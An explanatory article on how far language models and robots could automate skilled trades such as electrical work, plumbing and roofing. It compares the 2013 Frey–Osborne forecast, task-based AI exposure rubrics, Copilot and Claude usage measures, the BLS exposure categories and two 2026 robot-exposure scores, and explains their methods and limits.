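# Whether AI and robots can automate skilled trades and other physical jobs

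## What it means for a job to be safe from AI

Skilled trades are manual occupations that people learn through apprenticeship or certification, such as electrical work, plumbing, carpentry and welding. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, a common piece of career advice has been that these jobs are safe from artificial intelligence (AI) and office jobs are not. Smith (2026), in *So You Think You Could Be An Electrician?*, summarizes the popular version as the claim that nobody should pay for a degree when union electricians earn six figures for work that AI cannot replace. Smith, who has been in construction for about thirty years, doubts much of this and notes that the people who repeat it mostly have degrees.

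Nine years before ChatGPT, the best-known academic forecast ranked roofers and carpenters among the workers most at risk from computers, and writers and lawyers among those least at risk. Opinion has since shifted a long way, partly because people use "safe" to mean several different things.

### Sites and tasks

Most trades work is on-site work, meaning the worker travels to whatever needs building or mending. Some sites are much harder for a machine than others. A structured setting, such as an assembly line or a warehouse, is arranged so that objects and movements are predictable. An unstructured site, such as an old house or a building site, differs each time and isn't arranged for machines.

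*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) contrasts most homes, where irregular objects and clutter stop wheeled robots, with supermarkets, factories and hospitals, which already have to let large wheeled objects through. People can also change the site to suit the machine. Kiva Systems, a warehouse-robot company that Amazon bought in 2012, stuck bar codes to the floor so its robots could navigate. Builders do something similar when they assemble parts of a house in a factory and truck them to the plot. Some welders work in car plants and others work under bridges, so a single prediction about whether welders can be automated will probably be wrong for one of these groups.

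Economists who study automation treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, because machines usually take over some tasks and leave others. The standard inventory for the United States is O\*NET, the government's database of the tasks and abilities that each occupation involves. The O*NET's *Electricians* page has 21 task statements, each with an importance score. These are the opening words of six of them:

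| Task statement | Importance | What it mostly takes |
|---|---|---|
| "Place conduit, pipes, or tubing, inside designated partitions, walls, or other concealed areas" | 91 | Hands, often in a tight space |
| "Connect wires to circuit breakers, transformers, or other components" | 83 | Hands |
| "Plan layout and installation of electrical wiring, equipment, or fixtures" | 80 | Desk work, once someone has seen the site |
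| "Diagnose malfunctioning systems, apparatus, or components" | 75 | Reasoning and hands together |
| "Provide preliminary sketches or cost estimates for materials or services" | 68 | Paperwork |
| "Perform business management duties, such as maintaining records or files" | 68 | Paperwork |

On a plain reading, seven of the 21 statements are planning, paperwork, supervision or advice, eleven are handwork, and three (testing, diagnosing and inspecting) need both. Electricians almost certainly spend less than a third of their hours on desk work, even though it makes up a third of the statements. In the surveys behind the same page, 96% of electricians use their hands continually or almost continually, 84% bend or twist their bodies that often, and 66% spend that much time on ladders, scaffolds or poles. A quarter never sit down. Asked how automated the job is, 93% answered "not at all". A score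 based on a job's tasks can change a lot depending on how the tasks are weighted.

### Four meanings of "safe"

Someone who calls a trade safe may mean that software cannot do its tasks. Language-model exposure measures how far a job's tasks match what AI software for text and other digital material can do. (A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next.) An electrician's exposure lies mainly in estimates, records and parts orders. Software cannot pull cable because it cannot handle physical objects on its own.

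Calling a job safe from AI can also mean that robots cannot do its tasks. Robot exposure is how closely a job's tasks match what machines can do when they sense and act in the physical world without a person steering them. It depends as much on the site as on the task. O\*NET treats fastening outlet boxes to walls as the same task everywhere, but for a robot, doing it on the identical walls of a new hotel is a very different problem from doing it in a century-old farmhouse.

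A task that a machine can do is cost-competitive only if the machine does it for no more than a worker is paid to do it. Even a robot that sets outlet boxes perfectly would cost more than the worker if two people had to carry it upstairs for twenty minutes' work.

Workers usually care about whether their jobs and wages will hold up. Displacement means that workers lose jobs, hours or pay because a machine or software does their tasks. Even a trade that is technically safe, because no machine can do it, may pay less if enough people leave office jobs and retrain for it.

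A job that is safe from AI can still be physically dangerous. Smith, who broke both heels in a construction accident at 20, points out that falls kill roofers and electrocution kills linesmen.

### Why exposure is not displacement

Exposure, of either kind, is how far a job's tasks match what a technology can do. Exposure alone is not evidence of job losses. Frey and Osborne said explicitly that they were not estimating how many jobs would disappear. They left out future wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, and they noted that automating some tasks may free workers for others.

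In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) trace the same point through the economics literature. David Autor has argued that technology displaces some tasks and creates demand for others. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo formalized this idea in a framework where the net result depends on whether enough new tasks appear.

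Suppose software takes over all of an electrician's quotes and record-keeping, giving her a few more hours a week to wire houses. If lower prices and shorter waits bring in enough extra customers, her town will employ as many electricians as before, or more. Otherwise it will employ fewer, but her exposure score is the same in both cases.

For any particular job, then, there are several questions to ask, and they go in this order:

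1. How much of the work can software do?
2. How much of it could robots do, judging by the tasks?
3. What do robots manage on real sites of this kind?
4. If a tool could help by reading images and video of the work, what would it need to see and know?
5. Would automating a task cost less than paying the worker to do it?
6. What happens to the number of jobs, and to pay?
7. Does the job's reputation match the answers?

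Asking the questions in this order saves effort, because there is little point in working out the price of a machine that cannot do the task. The question about jobs and pay has to be answered separately, whatever the answers to the earlier ones.

### The 2013 forecast

In a paper published in a journal in 2017, Frey and Osborne of Oxford estimated the probability of automation for each of 702 US occupations. They first worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to read the O\*NET descriptions of 70 occupations they felt confident classifying. They marked an occupation 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not.

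They then picked nine O\*NET ratings to represent the things machines were bad at. Three were physical (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces), two covered creativity (originality and knowledge of fine arts), and four were social (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others). A statistical model called a Gaussian process classifier learned how the nine ratings related to the 70 marks. It gives each job a hidden score *f* and turns it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−f)), so *f* = 0 means even odds and a higher *f* means a more automatable job.

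As a check, the researchers trained the model on half of the marked jobs and compared its guesses for the other half with their own marks, repeating this with a hundred random splits. It scored 0.89 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The marks therefore followed a consistent pattern in the ratings, but they could still have been wrong.

Among the 702 occupations, the model's estimated probability of automation was 0.15 for electricians, 0.35 for plumbers, 0.72 for carpenters, 0.90 for roofers and 0.94 for welders. It was 0.035 for lawyers, 0.038 for writers and 0.042 for developers of software applications. Frey and Osborne classed anything above 0.7 as high risk, which covered 47% of US employment. So even in 2013, the estimated risk varied widely among the trades and was low for electricians.

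Roofers' score of 0.90 is the model's probability that machines could do the entire occupation at some unspecified time, "perhaps a decade or two" away, not the share of a roofer's tasks that machines could do. The individual scores are also less reliable than their two decimal places make them look. Plumbers were marked 0 by hand, but the model, which allows for errors in those marks, gave them 0.35. It gave waiters 0.94, though they were also marked 0 by hand.

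Dexterity was supposed to be an obstacle to automation, yet the average rating for manual dexterity was 36 in the high-risk group and 22 in the low-risk group. The average for originality was 32 in the high-risk group and 51 in the low-risk group. Jobs seem to have scored low mostly because they involved invention and dealing with people, while manual skill gave little protection.

Frey and Osborne expected robots' problems with perception and manipulation to outlast the next decade or two. Their argument that construction could be automated relied on prefabrication, which moves the work into a factory where conditions are uniform enough for robots to do it.

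### Moravec's observation

Roboticists, by contrast, had long held that the reasoning people find difficult is easier to mechanise than the perception and movement they find effortless. This view is usually called Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) recalled that the first electronic computers did the work of thousands of clerks. When researchers had such computers control cameras and arms, the machines took hours to find and grasp a few wooden blocks, and did it unreliably.

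Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have competed at seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and human brains inherit the result. Longhand arithmetic is recent, and the brain is poorly suited to it, so early computers easily beat people at it and looked cleverer than they were. Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match the brain, starting with the retina, which makes about ten million detections of edges and motion per second. A robot's program needs a few hundred instructions for each, or more than a billion per second in total. Scaling up by weight of nervous tissue, he got about 100 trillion instructions per second for a whole brain, a million times what a personal computer managed in 1999, though he called the extrapolation risky.

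By Moravec's reasoning, computers would take over information work first and leave construction, repair and cleaning "in human hands". He expected this to be temporary, though people now quote the idea as if it were permanent. He attributed the gap to computing power, expected it to close in two or three more decades, and suggested that robots able to do almost any simple chore might exist by 2010, which did not happen. His argument is a reason to expect physical work to be automated later than information work, but it doesn't provide a reliable date.

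### Old scores beside new ones

Language models made Moravec's ordering visible to everybody. They draft, summarise, program and converse, which covers much of what had given professional jobs low risk scores in the 2013 table. Frey and Osborne partly anticipated this. They wrote that software engineers' work might soon be largely automatable, but their appendix gave applications developers only a 0.042 probability of automation.

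Broady and colleagues compare the 2013 probabilities with scores from Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues, who analysed 200,000 anonymised US conversations with Microsoft's Copilot assistant from nine months of 2024. The scores combine how much of an occupation's work people bring to Copilot with how successfully it helps. They measure observed exposure, which researchers estimate from records of what people use AI systems for.

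| Occupation | 2013 probability | Copilot score | Employment, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | 0.40 | −51% |
| Cement masons | 0.94 | 0.01 | +5% |
| Roofers | 0.90 | 0.01 | +5% |
| Roofers' helpers | 0.72 | 0.01 | −42% |
| Prosthodontists (dentists who fit replacement teeth) | 0.055 | 0.02 | +55% |
| Mathematicians | 0.047 | 0.39 | −16% |
| Writers and authors | 0.038 | 0.45 | +4% |

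Roofers' figures of 0.90 and 0.01 are compatible because they measure different things. The 0.90, a probability of automation estimated in 2013, allowed for any computer-controlled equipment, including robots and factory prefabrication. The 0.01 is a Copilot score and covers only a chat assistant. A roofer can be safe from Copilot and still be exposed to a roofing machine.

The reversal is also less clear-cut than the popular story suggests. In Chicago Fed slides on the same comparison, the average Copilot score is 28% for jobs in the old low-risk group, 21% for moderate risk and 17% for high risk. There are many exceptions, such as telemarketers, who are high on both measures, and prosthodontists, who are low on both. Electricians, plumbers and carpenters are missing because the comparison includes only the jobs with the 40 highest and 40 lowest Copilot scores. Omitting jobs with middling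 scores probably makes the contrast look sharper than it would across all jobs.

Neither set of scores predicted employment especially well. Between 2019 and 2024, the old high-risk group lost 3% of its jobs on average, the moderate group lost 6% and the low-risk group gained 8%, while average wages rose by more than a fifth in all three. Total employment in the occupations with the highest Copilot scores grew by 4%. In those with the lowest scores, it fell by about 1%, after a sharp drop in the pandemic.

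These averages depend heavily on which occupations are included. Each occupation in the risk groups counts equally, so a 131% rise in the number of fashion and other models raises the high-risk average; without them, the group's loss is about 6%. The slides include three more occupations, which reduces the low-risk gain from 8% to 1.9%. The period also ends only two years after ChatGPT appeared, which is too soon to say much about how language models affect jobs. Employment can also move in opposite directions within a trade. Employment of roofers rose by 5% while employment of their helpers fell by 42%, although both occupations have the same Copilot score.

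## Scoring how much of a trade job software can do

Researchers score a job's exposure to language models in two main ways. Some judge, task by task, whether the software could speed up the work. Others count the tasks people bring to AI systems, using records of conversations. Construction trades tend to score near the bottom on both measures, but a trade's score depends a good deal on how researchers treat its paperwork.

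### Could a model halve the time?

Most later work builds on the rubric that Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, wrote for sorting O\*NET tasks. Raters picture a worker of average skill who has a laptop and the best language model OpenAI offered at the time. They then choose one of four labels:

- E0, no exposure: the model cannot halve the time the task takes at equal quality, or the task involves a lot of dealing with people in person.
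- E1, direct exposure: a chat model alone can halve the time.
- E2, exposure through software: the model alone cannot halve the time, but it is easy to imagine software built around it that would, for example by searching a firm's records.
- E3, exposure through images: the time would fall significantly if the model could also view and create pictures.

The imagined model was modest by today's standards. It could take in about 2,000 words and had no facts from the past year unless the worker supplied them. Even the E3 version could not process video or reliably read measurements from a picture.

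There are three ways to turn the labels into a score for an occupation. The lowest score, α, is the share of tasks at E1. The highest, ζ, is the share at E1, E2 or E3. The one people usually quote is in between:

β = (share of tasks at E1) + 0.5 × (share of tasks at E2 or E3)

Tasks that O\*NET lists as core count twice as much as supplemental ones. Human raters and GPT-4 applied the rubric, and they agreed about 66% of the time under the β weighting. The human raters were the researchers and contractors who had reviewed model output for OpenAI. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that the raters did not come from a diverse range of occupations, and that good labels would have to come from people who do the jobs or know them in depth.

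Applying the rubric by hand to six of the electrician's tasks gives roughly these labels, though the published ones may differ:

| Electrician's task | Likely label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Placing conduit in concealed areas | E0 | Nearly all the time goes on handwork |
| Connecting wires to breakers and other components | E0 | Handwork again |
| Diagnosing malfunctioning systems | E0, arguably E2 | Software can suggest causes, but somebody has to open the panel and test |
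| Planning the layout of wiring | E2 | Needs software that can use the building's plans |
| Providing sketches or cost estimates | E2 | Needs the firm's prices and some drawing ability |
| Maintaining records or files | E2 | Needs access to the firm's files |

Diagnosis is hard to score. In one of the rubric's examples, an inspector's task of adjusting and repairing equipment is E0 because more than half of it requires hands. By the same reasoning, fault-finding is E0 if most of the time is spent reaching and testing circuits, and E2 if most of it is spent working out what the readings mean. Which of these takes longer probably depends on the fault.

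If the seven desk-work statements among the electrician's 21 score E2 and the other fourteen score E0, then with equal weights α is 0, β is 3.5/21 or about 0.17, and ζ is 7/21 or about 0.33. Scoring all seven as E2 is probably generous, since supervising people on site involves enough personal contact to count as E0. If desk work fills only a tenth of an electrician's hours, weighting the tasks by time lowers β to 0.05. The average β across all occupations was 0.30 with human raters and 0.34 with GPT-4.

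Thirty-four occupations had no exposed tasks on any of the measures. They include cement masons, stonemasons, power-line installers and the helpers of plumbers, carpenters and roofers. Plumbers, carpenters, roofers and electricians are not on the list, presumably because they write estimates and order parts, which their helpers do not.

### Counting what people use AI for

People don't use AI for everything it could help with. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a measure called observed exposure, which combines what AI can do with how people use it. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as one a model could speed up and people have brought it to Claude often enough for work. Fully automated use gets full weight, and use that assists a person gets half. An occupation's score is the average of its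 task scores, weighted by the time each task takes.

AI was used for far fewer tasks than it could help with, even in office work. Models could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical jobs, but Claude covered 33% of them. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics and dishwashers, were in occupations with zero coverage.

The measure can miss AI use in the trades. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, point out that a task rated E0 in 2023 cannot score above zero however often people use Claude for it. If GPT-4 had labelled fault diagnosis E0, the task would count as unused even if thousands of electricians asked Claude about tripping breakers every morning.

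Microsoft's researchers avoided this by starting from the conversations. The Copilot scores that Broady and colleagues set beside the 2013 forecast come from Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*. They matched each conversation to 332 general work activities, such as explaining or repairing something, which many occupations share. An occupation's score is a sum over its activities. Each activity adds

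(completion rate) × (share of conversations in which Copilot could handle at least a moderate part of the activity) × (the activity's importance to the job)

provided that the activity makes up at least 0.05% of Copilot use. Otherwise it adds nothing. An activity with an 80% completion rate, a 50% share and a tenth of the job's importance would add 0.04.

Tomlinson and colleagues calculate this twice, once from what the person was trying to do and once from what Copilot did, and average the results. When someone asks how to replace a dead socket, for example, the person is trying to make a repair, but Copilot only explains how. In the second calculation, the researchers give physical tasks no weight, because a text program cannot do them. They conclude that in job groups with a lot of physical work, such as installation, maintenance and repair, people may use AI more as an assistant than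 as a substitute.

Because the activities are shared across occupations, a homeowner's question about a socket can raise the score for electricians. The conversations also come from a free consumer product, so they don't include whatever trade firms do with specialised software.

### The government's four categories

On 27 August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the official employment projections, sorted 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high relative AI exposure. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* describes the five-step procedure.

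1. BLS took five existing scores. Two are the Anthropic and Microsoft measures of use. Three are theoretical: Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, a version of the same rubric that Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang ran on the older model GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a score by Felten, Raj and Seamans that links ten AI applications to the abilities a job requires.
2. It turned every score into a percentile rank, which is the share of occupations with a strictly lower score in the same source. Eloundou and colleagues publish six scores, three from human raters and three from GPT-4, so BLS ranked all six and used the median rank.
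3. It filled the gaps. Of 4,155 combinations of occupation and source, 211 were missing, and BLS estimated them from the other sources and the occupation's broad group.
4. It took the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two usage ranks. (The median of two numbers is their average.)
5. Each occupation now had two numbers, like a point on a chart. A clustering algorithm, which groups points that lie close together, divided the occupations into the four categories.

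Cement masons have no exposed tasks in Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, the lowest possible score, so their rank in that source is 0. Their Anthropic rank must also be 0, because that measure leaves out tasks with no theoretical exposure. Their Copilot score of 0.01 is among the forty lowest. Their usage median is therefore close to 0, and their theoretical median is the smaller of the two remaining theoretical ranks. They almost certainly land in the low category. Plumbers and electricians have some exposed tasks, so they start a little higher on the theoretical side.

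*Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) also lists firefighters, dental hygienists and housekeeping cleaners in the low group. The technology news site TechInformed reports that 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total, rank as very high, including web developers and customer service representatives.

The ranks and categories compare occupations with one another, so they would stay the same if AI doubled every occupation's score. BLS says that a low rating does not mean an occupation is "safe from future technological change". It also says that the categories are not forecasts of employment or wages and do not separate automation from assistance.

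### How well software does the written work

None of these scores directly measures the quality of the output. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested this in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They used GPT-4 to pick out the 11,768 of 18,786 O\*NET tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote short, realistic examples of these tasks, and more than 40 models answered them in text. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9 without knowing that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer, at a minimal standard, without edits.

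In the first release, which had more than 17,000 ratings, answers to construction and extraction tasks passed 71.0% of the time, compared with 55.9% for computer and mathematical tasks. The pass rate was highest for installation, maintenance and repair, at 72.5%, and lowest for legal work, at 46.8%. By July 2026, with 60,845 ratings, the rates were 68.4% for construction and 55.6% for computer work.

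The construction figure covers only written work, such as an estimate or a safety notice, because the screening had already removed the purely physical tasks. It therefore doesn't show that software is better at building than at programming. The remaining construction tasks may be easier than the programming ones. The first release also had only 210 construction ratings, covering 42 examples with five answers each.

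If a third of an electrician's task statements pass the screening and models succeed on 68% of those, models succeed on about 23% of all the statements, which account for a smaller share of the hours. Raters judged text on a screen, with all the necessary information supplied, and nobody checked whether a suggested repair worked. An answer about an electrical fault can look acceptable to an electrician and still be wrong for the particular house.

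The averages also include old and small models, the earliest from June 2023. Mertens and colleagues estimate that leading models' success rate on tasks that take people three to four hours rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. Current software is therefore well able to do the written work in the trades, which get low scores because they involve so little of it.

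### How much the agreement between measures is worth

Nordqvist reports that the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, compared seven measures of occupational exposure in February 2026. Their scores varied most for jobs near the top of the exposure range and consistently showed minimal exposure for plumbers.

The seven measures are probably weaker evidence than their number suggests, because such measures tend to have a lot in common. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) compares eleven indices across 207 occupations using principal component analysis, a way of finding the common patterns behind many variables. One pattern, roughly how much a job involves thinking and information, accounts for 62% of the variation, and all eleven indices rise with it. The BLS sources overlap more directly, since three of the five use Eloundou and colleagues' rubric or ratings. The measures are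 useful for separating plumbing from desk work, but they don't show whether robots could do the plumbing. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) finds that robot exposure tends to be higher where language-model exposure is lower.

The measures may also be out of date. BLS notes that its theoretical sources assume AI no better than that of mid-2023, and that most of its sources focus on language and leave out image and video generation. To test whether updating the assumptions would change much, Mouchel and colleagues had seven openly available models re-rate all 18,796 pairs of occupation and task in O\*NET under a 2026 rubric. The rubric describes a system that can plan, browse the web, understand images and video, and work in ordinary office programs through the worker's own accounts. The system has no physical sensors and cannot move anything.

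Scores for physical tasks barely changed between the 2023 and 2026 ratings. The share of these tasks scoring 0.10 or below was 79.3% in 2023. In 2026 it was 83.5% with the seven models weighted equally, and 89.8% with them weighted to match Claude usage. Part of the reason is probably a stricter method, in which each model splits a task into steps and labels it by whichever step takes the most time. The raters were also fairly small models working from written descriptions of tasks, so they may have underestimated what a good system could do with a photograph of a fuse board. Still, if three years of progress had put many physical tasks within reach of software alone, the ratings should have shown some sign of it.

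The weight on E2 and E3 mattered much more. With the 2023 ratings, 5.5 million US workers are in occupations scoring above 0.5 if the weight is 0, 36.2 million if it is 0.5, and 74.1 million if it is 1. Mouchel and colleagues argue that the right weight can't be determined from data, because it depends on how much credit to give software that nobody has built yet. Raising the weight from 0 to 1 moves the score of the electrician above, whose desk tasks are all E2, from 0 to 0.33. A system that works in ordinary office programs would turn some of those E2 labels into E1, so her α would rise without any change in her job.

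People use AI for some tasks that score low. Of the 1,288 tasks with recorded Claude use, 304 scored E0 in the version weighted to match that use. Mouchel and colleagues found that most of these tasks include some drafting or documentation, but that the slow part of the work is something else. Much of a plumber's work also fits this description.

All five BLS sources also treat a job as a set of independent parts. Nordqvist gives the example of a repair, which may need diagnosis, access to the site, manual skill, safety checks and someone to take responsibility for the result. The customer is paying for the finished repair, so a faster quote saves a few minutes of work but doesn't reduce the need for a plumber.

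### Low exposure and hard conditions

Jobs that software is less able to do often have worse working conditions. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026) compares language-model exposure with 21 O\*NET ratings of working conditions in 754 US occupations. The ratings cover hazards, dirt, weather, repetition and how little say workers have over their tasks. Among occupations in the same broad family, those with exposure one standard deviation higher scored about 0.34 standard deviations lower on the combined index of bad conditions.

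Most of that link disappears once Yu accounts for how much climbing, kneeling, bending and standing a job involves. The figure drops to 0.09, and after further adjustment for training and wages the confidence interval includes zero. When Felten, Raj and Seamans's score replaces the language-model score, a smaller link of about 0.19 remains. So a low exposure score mostly identifies physical jobs, and physical jobs tend to have worse conditions.

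Yu counts 286 occupations with worse-than-median working conditions and exposure at or below the median on both measures. They account for about 41 million jobs, or 31.6% of employment in the sample. Construction labourers are among them, scoring two standard deviations above average for dirty conditions and about 0.9 above for both danger and dullness. Someone leaving an office job for one of these occupations to escape AI has reason to compare the working conditions of the two jobs.

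Yu also warns that low exposure does not protect workers from other kinds of automation, or from software that manages them. A dispatch program could change who plans a driver's day without changing the hazards of the road. The same would apply to a plumber whose firm uses software to set the route and the time allowed for each job.

### What software does inside a trade firm

In Nordqvist's rough division of a plumbing job, AI software can answer the customer's enquiry, suggest possible causes of a leak, prepare a quote and book the visit, but it cannot go into an unfamiliar building, reach a damaged pipe in a confined space and repair it safely. This is a journalist's description rather than a measurement, but it fits the rubric well.

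A chat model can draft a reply to an enquiry on its own. A quote also needs the firm's prices and someone's description of the site, and a booking needs the calendar. Looking up a wiring or plumbing code means searching a long document and answering questions about it, which the 2023 rubric lists as a typical E2 use. The tradesperson still has to know which rule applies to the job, and has to check the answer because an inspector will hold the firm, not the software, responsible for the work.

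Fault-finding advice has the least certain value of these uses. A model can list likely reasons a breaker trips every evening, and an apprentice might learn a lot from the list. Whether it saves an experienced electrician any time depends on how often the cause is something she would not have checked first, which none of the exposure scores measure.

The possible savings are easy to estimate for a given firm. If a self-employed electrician spends six hours of a 45-hour week on enquiries, quotes, records and code questions, software that halves that time saves three hours, or about 7% of the week. In a larger firm, the plumbers may do almost no paperwork because a receptionist, an estimator and a bookkeeper do it for them. Software would save those plumbers very little time, and most of the exposure would fall on the office staff.

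## Scoring how much of it robots can do

Most of the work in the trades could be taken over only by machines that move. In autumn 2026, two research groups scored jobs by their exposure to robots. Their rankings agree fairly well overall, and both place drivers high. The rankings differ on repair work, which many electricians and plumbers do all day, because the groups built their scores differently.

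### Rating the place a robot needs

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), by Maxim Massenkoff and Russell Legate-Yang, examines work task by task. It counts only autonomous machines as robots, so self-driving taxis qualify but nail guns don't.

Claude rated about 19,000 O\*NET tasks from about 900 occupations. It gave each physical task one of four levels, based on how orderly a place has to be for today's robots to do the task there.

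| Level | Where today's robots can do the task | Share of all US working hours | Share of physical working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nowhere | 12% | 26% |
| 1 | Only in a place designed around robots, such as an assembly line | 23% | 50% |
| 2 | In a fairly orderly place where people also work, such as a warehouse | 10% | 22% |
| 3 | On an unstructured site, such as a street | 1% | 2% |

Physical tasks make up 46% of working hours. Levels 1 to 3 add up to 34% of all hours, or 74% of the physical ones, which is the source of headlines about robots doing three-quarters of physical work. Two-thirds of the time in levels 1 to 3 is at level 1. Level 3, which covers unstructured sites, accounts for 1%. Streets are the example of such a site, so some of that 1% is presumably driving, which leaves even less for building or repairing things in ordinary houses.

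Taxi driving and warehouse packing score high. *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean news report on the study, puts the share of packing work that robots can do at 97%. Nursing and general repair score low because today's robots can do little of that work even in a highly controlled setting.

The difference between level 0 and level 1 matters a lot for the trades. Prefabrication could work for a level 1 task, such as cutting and joining pipe for a hundred identical bathrooms. It doesn't help with a level 0 task, such as freeing a corroded valve if a robot can't do that even on a workbench.

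A job can be harder to automate than its best-known task. Robots with cameras and AI can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and checks the finished work, as 최 reports. *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* (中村, 2026), an article on the same study for a Japanese technology site, adds that lining up heavy pieces and reaching awkward places need separate machinery. Legate-Yang and Massenkoff therefore weight each task's rating by the share of the job's time it takes, which gives every occupation a score between 0 and 3.

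Anthropic also combined the robot ratings with exposure to language models. Robots or language models can do or speed up tasks that take up about 80% of working time. The rest, which includes general repair, is either highly interpersonal or needs physical skills that robots lack. If language models can't help with the 12% of hours at level 0, the interpersonal work makes up only about 8% of all hours. By this count, more working time is unexposed because robots lack the physical skills than because the work needs a human presence.

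Each year, robots have become able to do about 2% of the physical work that they previously couldn't. At that pace, the share of physical hours at level 0 would fall from 26% to about 21% in ten years and halve in 34 years. This rough calculation assumes that robots that learn from data will improve no faster than earlier ones did. It also probably counts a task as soon as a robot can do it in a specially prepared place, which could be long before one can do it in a kitchen.

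Legate-Yang and Massenkoff also estimate that robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of tasks, and that jobs more exposed to robots have had larger falls in pay and employment over the past 50 years.

All of these are estimates from documents, and 中村 points out that nobody measured the 34% in workplaces. Claude supplied the time and cost estimates as well as the ratings, and where it had no example of a robot doing a task, it sometimes inferred the answer from a similar task. That inference could easily be wrong in the trades, where two tasks may sound alike but differ in the one respect that makes one of them too hard for a robot. For example, a robot that can tighten a new fitting on a bench may not be able to tighten an old one inside a wall.

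Published demonstrations also tend to overstate what robots can do, because developers rarely release videos of failures. According to the research group Epoch AI, the tasks that robots already do commercially, such as warehouse picking and delivery, are simpler ones where purpose-built systems work well. For these reasons, the 34% is more likely to overestimate than underestimate what robots could do reliably today.

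### Scoring abilities instead of tasks

In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, published in October, Sebastian Sartor, Robert Seamans and Neil Thompson compared the abilities a job requires with the capabilities robotics researchers are trying to build, rather than asking whether a robot has already done a task. Seamans had used the same approach for software in his earlier score with Felten and Raj.

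Google's Gemini model extracted capabilities from 78 academic, industry and standards documents and condensed them to 16, in eight groups. The manipulation group, for example, covers grasping, dexterous handling, tool use and the handling of soft or unpredictable objects. Other groups include locomotion, perception, planning and working with people.

O\*NET rates every occupation on 52 abilities, from manual dexterity to written expression. Matching each ability with each of the 16 capabilities gives 832 pairs. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, rated how closely the two items in each pair are related, from 0 to 4. It rated each pair 20 times, five times each in the role of a robotics engineer, an occupational therapist, an industrial engineer and a safety inspector. Dividing the average rating by four gives a number X between 0 and 1.

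An ability's total relatedness, R, is the sum of its 16 X values. For manual dexterity, the four manipulation capabilities contribute 1 each. The two capabilities for working with people together contribute 1.18, mostly because of physical collaboration, and the other ten add 1.83. The total, after rounding, is 7.00, compared with an average of about 4.2 over all 52 abilities.

The score for an occupation is then a weighted average of these totals:

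raw score = Σ (R × w) ÷ Σ w, where w = (importance ÷ 5) × (level ÷ 7)

O\*NET rates each ability's importance to a job from 1 to 5 and the level the job requires from 0 to 7. In the last step, Sartor and colleagues subtract the average raw score of all 774 occupations and divide by the standard deviation, so a final score of +1 is one standard deviation above the average occupation.

Here are three invented jobs that each use only three abilities. The fives and sevens cancel in the division, so the weights can simply be importance times level.

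| Invented job | Manual dexterity (R = 7.00) | Spatial orientation (R = 11.75) | Oral expression (R = 1.54) | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe fitter | 4 × 4 = 16 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 5.96 |
| Crane operator | 3 × 3 = 9 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 8.87 |
| Receptionist | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 3.07 |

The pipe fitter's score is (16 × 7.00 + 4 × 11.75 + 9 × 1.54) ÷ 29 = 5.96. The crane operator scores much higher because spatial orientation (knowing where you are and where things are around you) has the highest total of all 52 abilities.

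The same thing happens in the real ranking. Pile-driver operators rank first of the 774 occupations, and crane operators are in the top twenty. Thirteen of the top twenty drive a vehicle or run heavy machinery, if airline pilots count as drivers. The others include hand sewers, tree trimmers and people who clean vehicles. The paper lists only the top and bottom twenty, and electricians and plumbers are in neither group.

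Sartor and colleagues also averaged the scores over the workers in each of 250 industries, which gives slight evidence about the trades. The group called "other specialty trade contractors," which includes site preparation and excavation firms, ranks 14th. Electrical and plumbing firms belong to a separate group, building equipment contractors, which is not in the top twenty but may still be well above average.

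### What the ability score leaves out

The formula has no term for how hard something is for a robot. If the invented pipe fitter's work became more delicate and the manual dexterity it requires rose from level 4 to level 6, her raw score would rise from 5.96 to 6.19. A job that needs more dexterity counts as more exposed because it relies more on an ability that robot-builders are working on, even if no robot has the dexterity it needs. Frey and Osborne, by contrast, treated dexterity as an obstacle to automation.

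Sartor and colleagues deliberately told the model to assume that the robot already has the capability and to ignore cost, reliability and readiness. They describe the result as an upper bound on where physical automation could affect work if robots learn to generalise across tasks and places. That bound is worth estimating, but someone choosing an apprenticeship this year needs a different estimate.

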